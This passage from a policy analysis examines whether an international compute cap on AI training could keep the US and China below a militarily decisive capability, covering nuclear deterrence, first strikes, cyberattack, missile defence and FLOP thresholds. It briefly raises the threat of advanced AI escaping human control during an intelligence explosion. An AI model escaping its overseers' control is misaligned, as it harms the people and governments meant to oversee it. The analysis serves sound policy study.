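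An equal run limit would still favor the country with faster research, because better algorithms produce a better model from the same FLOP. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year in China, and that American efficiency compounds 1.9 times as fast. After one year, an American model trained at the limit would be as good as a Chinese model trained with 2.7 times the permitted compute, and after two years with about seven times. This probably overstates China's disadvantage, because discoveries get harder to make. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, efficiency has grown in proportion to total research effort. A laboratory that kept 3.5 times its rival's effort would then end up about 3.5 times as efficient, and the gap would stop growing. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that lead is worth between four and five months of frontier progress. Leaks would shrink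 it further, since AI Futures Project observes that companies constantly learn each other's methods by reading published papers, using rival models and hiring each other's staff.

Lowering the run limit alone could make research easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that research depends on how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number is the firm's research compute divided by the compute of one such training run. Suppose America has enough research compute for 900 runs at the limit and China has enough for 100. If a treaty made the limit ten times lower and left the quotas unchanged, America could run 9,000 full-size experiments and China 1,000. Both would find better algorithms for small models sooner, and America's lead in experiments would grow from 800 to 8,000. A run limit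 also leaves most research compute untouched. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

### What could change the ratio

Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research without falling behind, because a laboratory with more compute can match a rival's pace using only part of it. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, he calculates, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much compute as China left for running models. That figure holds if the United States starts with nine units of compute to China's one and matches the Chinese effort only once, which leaves it 8.5 units to China's 0.5. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China.

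He considers three objections. China might pool its compute while the United States cannot, export controls might fail during a slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident and let China pull ahead.

The objection with the most support in other sources is that a state with fewer chips can narrow the gap by pooling them in one project. AI Futures Project argues that the quality of the best model depends on how much compute a single project can use. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, but even Google had only about 15 per cent. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project, which then has 10 per cent of the world total. The leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent, so a national ratio of five to one becomes at most two to one between the projects. *Securing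 the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will centralise its chips in this way so that at least one of its laboratories comes close to parity in training.

Under the square-root rule, a project with twice the compute of another does research only 1.4 times as fast. Pooling its companies' chips would therefore help China a good deal in research, but it would not increase the number of model copies that the country as a whole could run. Equal quotas would also not guarantee equal research, because a government that could direct all its companies' chips to one project would have an advantage over one that could not.

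Failed export controls could change the ratio itself. An Astral Codex Ten essay reports projections by the Institute for Progress of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the United States allowed large sales of advanced chips, its advantage would fall to about two to one. In the ratio form with m at 1, a two-to-one advantage gives the stronger side a 0.67 probability of winning, just under the 0.7 at which attacking becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. Under that form, a change in trade policy could therefore bring the probability below the threshold, which no reduction in the ceiling could do. Washington would hardly see this as a solution, since the essay treats the loss of the American advantage as a disaster.

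If a country loses the lead by accident, growing compute normally helps it recover. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a research path that would take half of a laboratory's compute today would take only an eighth if the laboratory started a year later. The same growth would help China. At that rate, a country with a ninth of its rival's compute would reach the rival's current level in 19 months, though the rival may have more by then. Fixed quotas would end this growth, so whichever country fell behind would have to catch up using the chips it already had. The ratio in a treaty therefore matters more the longer the quotas stay frozen.

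### Which limits reach the number of copies

A treaty could add other limits to a cap on training runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors verify how AI companies divide their compute, and that companies then move much of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that capping the share for capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They aim to gain time rather than to balance two states, and a cap on shares would leave the ratio between states unchanged, because a state with nine times its rival's compute could still use nine times as much for capabilities research.

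Capping capabilities research at the same fixed amount for both countries would equalise their research, but it would leave even more American compute for running models. The table compares these options for one country with nine units of compute and another with one, assuming that each uses half its compute for research unless the treaty prevents it.

| Treaty limit | Research compute, US and China | Compute for other uses, US and China |
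|---|---|---|
| Run limit only | 4.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 and 0.5 |
| Run limit, research at most 15% of compute | 1.35 and 0.15 | 7.65 and 0.85 |
| Run limit, research at most 0.15 units each | 0.15 and 0.15 | 8.85 and 0.85 |
| Run limit, both quotas cut to a tenth | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.05 |

A run limit alone therefore does not make the ratio of quotas harmless, and both limits on research increase the number of copies that the larger country can run. Of these options, only lower quotas reduce that number, and they leave the ratio at nine to one. Lowering the quotas is enough if the advantage depends on the difference between the two countries' numbers of copies, or if those numbers matter only above some threshold. If the advantage depends on the ratio, the treaty also has to bring the quotas closer together. Either change would fall mainly on the United States. Cutting both quotas to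 a tenth would take 8.1 units from the United States and 0.9 from China, and the United States would lose much of its capacity to run AI on a large scale.

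## Which AI capabilities would be decisive

The second premise requires a level of AI capability below which neither state could overpower the other, regardless of how their compute compared. Whether such a level exists depends on what AI would have to do to defeat a country with nuclear weapons. There is little evidence on this. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too new for anyone to assess its effects empirically. Analysts therefore argue from physics, engineering and Cold War history.

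*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists the capabilities that believers in a decisive advantage have in mind, including defences against nuclear attack, crippling cyberattacks, huge drone swarms, automated industry and new weapons of mass destruction such as bioweapons. Bioweapons seem to fit the danger level better than the decisive level. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), the political scientist James Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using them than about states doing so, partly because a state that released a pathogen would have to keep its own people from catching it.

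### What a lead has to overcome

Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a lead is decisive only if the leading state can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level. That would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions, and they think it far from clear that any state could.

Fearon explains that the bar for a decisive capability is so high because a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat the enemy's army first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares past conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side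 bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

In Powell's inequality, retaliation keeps an attacker's losses high, so a decisive capability would have to prevent most of those losses. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to do this in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the rival's entire arsenal, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks the rival's leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles the rival fires back.

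### Finding and destroying every weapon

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with its own noise. Winter-Levy says submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that this could work. Radar satellites can in some conditions spot a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Winter-Levy replies that most such drones have little endurance and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. The hunted state could also jam the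 sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which the United States does not. AI looks more promising for finding these, because American agencies probably collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and China parades its launchers in public. Software trained on those images could shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bombard. But a state can counter this cheaply by hanging netting over its roads, building decoy trucks or making the real ones drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

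The attacker also has to destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces at once. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and AI gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of ten). At 99 per cent for each submarine, it rises to 90 per cent. For a hundred mobile launchers at 99 per cent each, it is 37 per cent. Independence is a simplification, since a new sensor might expose the whole fleet or an unforeseen decoy might hide it. Still, missing even one submarine could be ruinous, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

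A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how confident an attacker would have to be. Let V be the value of victory, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and π the probability that it succeeds. Leaving aside the cost of mounting the attack, a strike is worthwhile if πV is greater than (1 − π)D, which means that

π > D / (V + D)

If the harm from retaliation would be ten times the gain from victory, a strike needs a better than 91 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. If the harm would be a hundred times the gain, it needs a better than 99 per cent chance. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, which is just short of the lower threshold, and it would still have to destroy the missile trucks and silos.

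Attackers would also have trouble estimating a first strike's chance of success. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could do so reliably, because a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable for any machine, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

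All this assumes a strike has to be close to perfect. Most academic theorists think so, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons could devastate the United States. But American policy has long rested on damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI becomes useful well before it can find every weapon, so the decisive level is lower. How much damage a government would accept is a political judgement, so engineers alone could not tell negotiators where the threshold lies.

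### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them, all in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. AI could improve the tracking, help tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps make interceptors lighter and cheaper. But it would need data from the rival's missile tests to learn what the decoys look like, and the rival can falsify that data.

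Even a perfect shield would stop only missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. For defence alone to be decisive, AI would have to block all these routes too, and Fearon doubts that anything short of mind control could guarantee that.

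Missile defence is more worrying when combined with a first strike. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its rival's defence stops 80 per cent of whatever it launches. If the country launches them all, 60 get through. If a first strike has already destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads, the country can launch only 15, and 3 get through. Neither capability comes close to disarming the country on its own, but together they might tempt a government that believes in damage limitation to strike first. A compute ceiling that kept each capability just short of being decisive alone might therefore still be too high.

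### Disabling cyberattack

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. His testimony drew on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He described a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind, as one of the "wonder weapons" such AI might supply.

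To overpower a nuclear state, a cyberattack would have to stop it from launching its missiles, or at least delay the launch until other weapons had destroyed them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command networks, and also the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, which include satellites, radars, command centres and aircraft. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. The attacker would probably need access to its rival's networks well in advance, risking discovery, and could test its malware only on copies built from incomplete knowledge.

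Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter for the same purpose, though Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Fearon points out that any disruption of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the government.

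Cyberattack could matter more in a conventional war. If each side has penetrated the other's systems, neither can trust its own forces to carry out a complicated operation, and Fearon thinks this distrust might help keep the peace. If only one side can both find intruders in its own networks and disable its rival's networks, its conventional forces could be far superior for a time. Such a lead might settle a regional war without threatening the loser's survival.

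### Massed autonomous weapons

Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's forecast of billions of drones. Drones could overpower a nuclear state only if they destroyed its nuclear forces or its leaders accepted conquest without using those forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that drone swarms might attack command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly, and might cause havoc without clearly crossing the threshold for a nuclear response. To be decisive, the swarms would still have to find the submarines and trucks that carry nuclear missiles first.

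Drones have had less dramatic effects so far. They helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow the Russian advance. Fearon guesses that better AI would favour defenders on land, because attackers must cross open ground where defenders can see and hit them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons. A state with better models would therefore also need factories, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

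A lead in drones and targeting could still decide who controls disputed territory. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region. A successful attack would severely harm American interests, but nuclear weapons would keep the United States itself secure, so China's advantage would not be decisive in the sense of the second premise. A ceiling just below the decisive level would therefore leave both governments with serious security reasons to care how their compute compares. At most, it could assure them that they would survive as independent powers.

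### Automated weapons research

Research could supply all the other capabilities. Pimpale lists six things that an attacker has to do to disarm a nuclear rival:

- prevent a launch on warning, before the first warheads land
- destroy the submarines
- destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the silos
- intercept whatever survives
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks these have protected deterrence because they cost too much, not because physics forbids them. For example, stopping a $1 million missile might take a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage, and a country could shield itself from the few missiles that its first strike had missed. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Even the taboo might weaken, because more accurate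 missiles could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

Pimpale's own cost figures suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for about 21 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production, including materials and technicians. If AI made research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3.1 million to $5.1 million, several times as much as the missile. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects some of that fall, because component prices include the supplier's research costs. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.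 But someone still has to weld, assemble and launch the hardware, and his forecast assumes no progress in robotics.

The scenario also requires a lasting lead, because it depends on the rival's costs not falling. If Chinese models remain about seven months behind American ones, Chinese missiles should become cheaper soon after American interceptors do, well before the United States could build the satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors.

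A common run limit might not remove this danger. With equally good models and nine times the compute, the United States could run nine times as many AI engineers and, under the square-root rule, do research three times as fast for as long as the treaty lasted. The run limit would have to be low enough that AI could not do most of the engineering, or the treaty would also have to limit the number of AI copies. Weapons research is therefore the military capability that least fits the idea of a single threshold. It might never produce a sudden breakthrough, but a lasting advantage in it could gradually lower the cost of everything else an attacker needs.

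### A lead of months or a lead of fifteen levels

LawAI argues in a commentary that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, but if it undermines deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins. If deterrence holds, a nuclear state doesn't need a compute ceiling to protect it from conquest. The argument for a low ceiling therefore depends on AI undermining deterrence, and on how suddenly that would happen.

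Aschenbrenner expects a sudden change. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that, if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster. A few months might then separate AI at roughly human level from AI far beyond it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds this view into its model. It assumes that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, dominates its rival in every domain, which leaves no credible second strike. Because the model assumes this dominance, it can't show that Fearon or Winter-Levy is wrong.

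Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. They picture AI advancing through a series of levels, where a state may have to be far ahead to gain a decisive advantage, for example at level 30 when its rival is at 15. People who expect a sudden change seem to assume that there is some level N at which AI gives its owner a decisive advantage even over a rival at level N − 1.

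Much then depends on how quickly AI moves through the levels. If each level takes three months, a seven-month lead amounts to a little over two levels, and a fifteen-level lead would take almost four years to build. If AI did the research and reached a new level every two weeks, a seven-month lead would amount to fifteen levels. Someone who thinks that no single level is decisive could therefore still fear a short lead if they expected an intelligence explosion.

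Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think a lead of that size would be hard to keep. A rival could steal the leading model. AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level can withstand the best-resourced states. A rival could also train its own model on the leading model's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion would make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would have the advantage. They don't consider these reasons conclusive, since AI might also help companies secure their models.

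If reaching a particular capability level is decisive, the natural remedy is to cap both states just below that level, and negotiators can leave their shares of compute unequal. If only a wide gap is decisive, a state is protected by staying close to its rival. Suppose the gap has to be fifteen levels. A state at level 20 is then safe from a rival at level 30 but not from one at level 35. A ceiling at level 34 would protect it, and negotiators could raise the ceiling whenever the weaker state advanced. If the states were only two or three levels apart, they would hardly need a ceiling for this purpose.

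People who expect gradual change still have reason to support one low ceiling, set below the point at which AI can greatly speed up its own development. Above that point, a lead of a few months could become a very wide gap before the weaker state had time to react. The ceiling would be meant to keep AI from advancing too fast, so the level at which particular weapons become possible would matter less.

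### Claude Mythos as a test case

The capabilities of 2026 models are most relevant to cyberattack. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has shown that AI can find weaknesses in software. He thinks an attacker could use this ability to confuse or delay a rival's early-warning systems, or to reduce its leaders' trust in them, but he doubts that anyone could hack the systems outright. He does not expect disarming strikes to become realistic until the mid-2030s.

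An AI that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them as well as help attackers exploit them. In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the software's owner repairs it, so a state gains an advantage by knowing about flaws that its rival has missed. Even if both states had models as good as Mythos, the one with more compute could run more copies and so search more code.

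Mythos thus seems to be strategically important but nowhere near decisive. A ceiling that kept AI below strategic importance would require negotiators to withdraw models already in use. If they wanted only to prevent a disarming strike, they could probably allow models like Mythos, but a country without such a model would still have reason to fear for its power grid, companies and conventional forces.

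### The economic edge

Mitre also warned the senators about a slower danger, which he called a systemic shift, in which AI might change the balance of power through the ordinary instruments of national strength. He noted that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. A country could therefore gain a great deal just by using AI more widely, even if that AI falls far short of a wonder weapon.

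Such gains accumulate and may have no threshold. If two economies start equal and one grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, the faster one is a third larger after ten years. The table shows how the gap depends on the faster country's growth rate. The last column shows how long that country would take to become 15 times as large as the other, which is America's current economic lead over Russia according to Winter-Levy.

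| Annual growth | Size ratio after 10 years | Size ratio after 20 years | Years until 15 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 93 |
| 10% and 2% | 2.1 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 20% and 2% | 5.1 | 26 | 17 |
| 30% and 2% | 11 | 128 | 11 |

Some researchers expect the faster kind of change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. A century of growth at 2 per cent a year multiplies an economy by about seven. If output kept pace with technology, a country that grew that much in ten years would have an economy about six times as large as that of a country that started equal and continued at 2 per cent.

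A country could also outgrow its rival without any lasting difference in policy or talent. If both grow at the same steady rate and one is a year behind, the ratio of their outputs stays constant. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more AI that does more work, the ratio grows. Suppose output is 100 divided by the number of years left until it would in theory become infinite. A country with ten years left produces 10, and a rival a year behind it produces 9.1. When the leader has one year left, it produces 100 and its rival 50. In any real economy, shortages of energy, land and materials would end this acceleration well before that point, but a one-year lag could still have become a large gap in output by then.

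Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics expect slower growth, because even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they can be used. If such delays held the faster country to growth of 5 per cent a year instead of 30, it would need 93 years, not 11, to become 15 times as large as its rival.

A much larger economy is not enough to overpower a nuclear state. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times richer than North Korea and still can't make it give way on issues it cares about. The richer state would have to buy something that removed the threat of retaliation. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, a country with ten times its rival's income can buy one for every missile without spending a larger share of that income. The United States already has more than ten times Russia's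 income, yet it has no such defence against Russia's missiles, partly because decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. There may therefore be no level of economic growth that is decisive in itself, but growth could help a country reach a decisive military capability.

If a low ceiling kept AI from improving much, each economy would gain from adopting the permitted models and then return to something like its old growth rate. Suppose adoption raised American output by 20 per cent and Chinese output by 10 per cent. The ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 9 per cent and stay there, instead of rising every year. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this protection.

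### Whether the weaker state has time to respond

Winter-Levy thinks deterrence depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. Adaptation can be very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine, which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If two economies start at the same size and grow at 5 and 2 per cent a year, the faster one would take 24 years to become twice as large as the other, more than twice the time needed to build the submarine. At 30 and 2 per cent, it would be 15 times as large after 11 years. Cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys and netting, take much less time than submarines.

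The weaker state also has to notice the danger. It could see new factories, satellite constellations and missile defences going up, so an economic or industrial lead should give it some warning. But it would get no warning if the leading state developed software that found mobile launchers in images it already had. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union was slow to react when the US Navy became good at tracking its submarines, roughly between the 1960s and the 1980s. It survived that mistake because the United States never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines. With much faster AI progress, a state might not survive a similar delay.

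A state that fears for its arsenal may respond by letting junior commanders launch weapons or by preparing to fire at the first warning of an attack, and either makes accidental war more likely. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are confident those forces would survive. Slow change also gives a declining state time to consider fighting before it gets weaker. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war.

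If compute quotas were frozen, the weaker state would have to rely on better algorithms, faster adoption of the AI it was allowed, and its nuclear forces. Beijing would therefore have good reason to refuse any deal that limited its submarines and mobile launchers as well as its compute.

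## Whether the limit can be set in advance

The third premise is that a compute cap can hold both states below the decisive level. Negotiators would have to choose the cap before anyone had built AI at that level, and they would express it in FLOP, although they are worried about what AI can do.

### Why proposals count FLOP

The fullest proposal for a run limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a limit on capabilities would be better in principle, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already exist. They can estimate the FLOP before training starts, so they are unlikely to exceed the limit by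 accident, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has and how long the chips ran can work out, mostly by multiplication, the largest training run the developer could have completed. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would need 12 days.

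Governments have already set thresholds for training compute, but only to decide who has extra duties, not to limit the size of a run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models pose a systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former US executive order, which set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

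### The proposed figures

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training a model receives after its main run. People could keep using models that predate the agreement. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

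These limits are far below what leading developers use. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and it describes both as only near the frontier. A training run at the proposed limit would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, but it says nobody knows how high a limit would be too high, or how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also thinks the best current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, and it expects algorithms to improve during the one or two years an agreement would take to come into force. The main argument for a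 higher limit is that larger training runs would be easier for inspectors to detect, but MIRI gave this little weight.

An earlier draft treaty for a global cap set its ban at the same 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹ and a yearly review of the ban. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and a limit on how fast a model may compute when running. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from test results, a thousandfold difference in training compute corresponds to about two years of progress at the frontier. People who share the aim of preventing superintelligence disagree by about that much over where to set the limit.

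### Below the danger level but perhaps not the decisive level

All these proposals aim to keep AI below the danger level. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would escape control and could cause human extinction. They add that a controlled one might give its owner "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". Because submarines are so hard to find, plausibly nothing short of superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. If so, a cap that prevents superintelligence also protects the weaker state.

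But the decisive level could be lower than the danger level, because military usefulness does not depend only on general intelligence. A program that finds missile launchers in satellite images does not need to write essays or prove theorems, and it would probably take much less compute to train than a leading general model. MIRI's agreement invites exemptions for specialised uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and its research ban is meant to leave room for narrow AI. These exceptions are sensible if the fear is superintelligence, but a government worried about losing its missile launchers would want different ones. Large numbers of permitted models could also speed up weapons research, even if no single model were dangerous.

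Negotiators might not have to locate the decisive level exactly if they could find a lower level that is certainly safe. Existing AI seems nowhere near decisive, so a cap that kept AI at its present level should satisfy the third premise. MIRI reasons similarly about the danger level. It hopes that unacceptable AI lies above today's best models but does not know how far above, so it recommends staying below those models as a precaution.

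This is the best case for the third premise, but it has two weaknesses. Armed forces have had the newest models for only a few months and have not yet built everything those models make possible. The cap would also have to hold capability at its present level, and a fixed number of FLOP does not do that.

### What scaling laws can predict

Developers forecast the results of a large training run by first training several small models with different amounts of compute. They measure each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, then plot loss against compute and extend the curve to larger amounts. These curves, known as scaling laws, help companies decide whether a larger model will be worth the money.

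To set a military ceiling, negotiators would have to estimate loss from FLOP, then test scores from loss, and finally what an army or intelligence agency could do from test scores. Scaling laws cover only the first step. MIRI points out that a loss figure means nothing by itself, and that matching tests to real uses is notoriously hard. Negotiators who knew that a model's loss would fall by 5 per cent would still not know whether it could blind an early-warning radar.

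Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a transformative model. It is based on the idea that if nobody could tell a model's work from a human's, the model could do the human's job. The resulting estimate is an amount of compute that should be enough to train such a model. A treaty limit would have to be an amount that is certainly too little to train a dangerous one, which could be far lower because a model might be dangerous long before its work was indistinguishable from a person's.

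Even forecasts of test results have wide margins. Ho and colleagues extend the trend of the past few years to predict that by October 2028 AI will handle tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The range is more than tenfold even assuming that the trend continues. They also found that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They attribute this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A treaty's drafters could not have learned from earlier models how much difference this would make.

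Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks reliable predictions might become possible if a treaty froze both, but for now both are improving fast.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and better algorithms and data make training g times as efficient each year. After t years, a run at that limit would produce as capable a model as a run of 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP would have at the start. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to be divided by gᵗ. Scher and colleagues use the long-standing estimate that g is 3. At that rate, a run at the original limit would after two years match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, so the limit would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

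That estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure, about 3.5. Other recent estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues' central figure is 6. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but acknowledged that his guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculated 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on how the results are averaged, and gave 20 as the expected figure for the following year.

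| Source | Yearly gain | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP equals after two years | Limit that would hold capability steady | Years until that limit falls to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²² | 2.0 |
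| MIRI, expected | 20 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 |
| MIRI, higher average | 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |

The last column matters because MIRI's monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP. Once the limit needed to hold capability steady has fallen to that level, a developer could match the strongest model the treaty originally allowed without declaring the run. On Ho's best guess, this would take two years.

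The uncertainty within each estimate is as large as the differences between them. Ho's 80 per cent range runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50 a year. After two years, the limit would have to be 2.5 × 10²³ at the low end of that range and 4 × 10²⁰, or 625 times lower, at the high end. Drafters who wrote a schedule of cuts into the treaty would have to guess which rate in that range was right.

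MIRI's high figures were controversial. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that two unusually inefficient models had produced the result. When the post's author removed them, the higher average fell only from 57× to 44× per year and the lower stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method exaggerates progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests and newer models use more compute at run time. But he agreed that 3× per year is too low. His own prediction for one level of capability implied that the necessary compute would fall nearly thirteenfold in a year.

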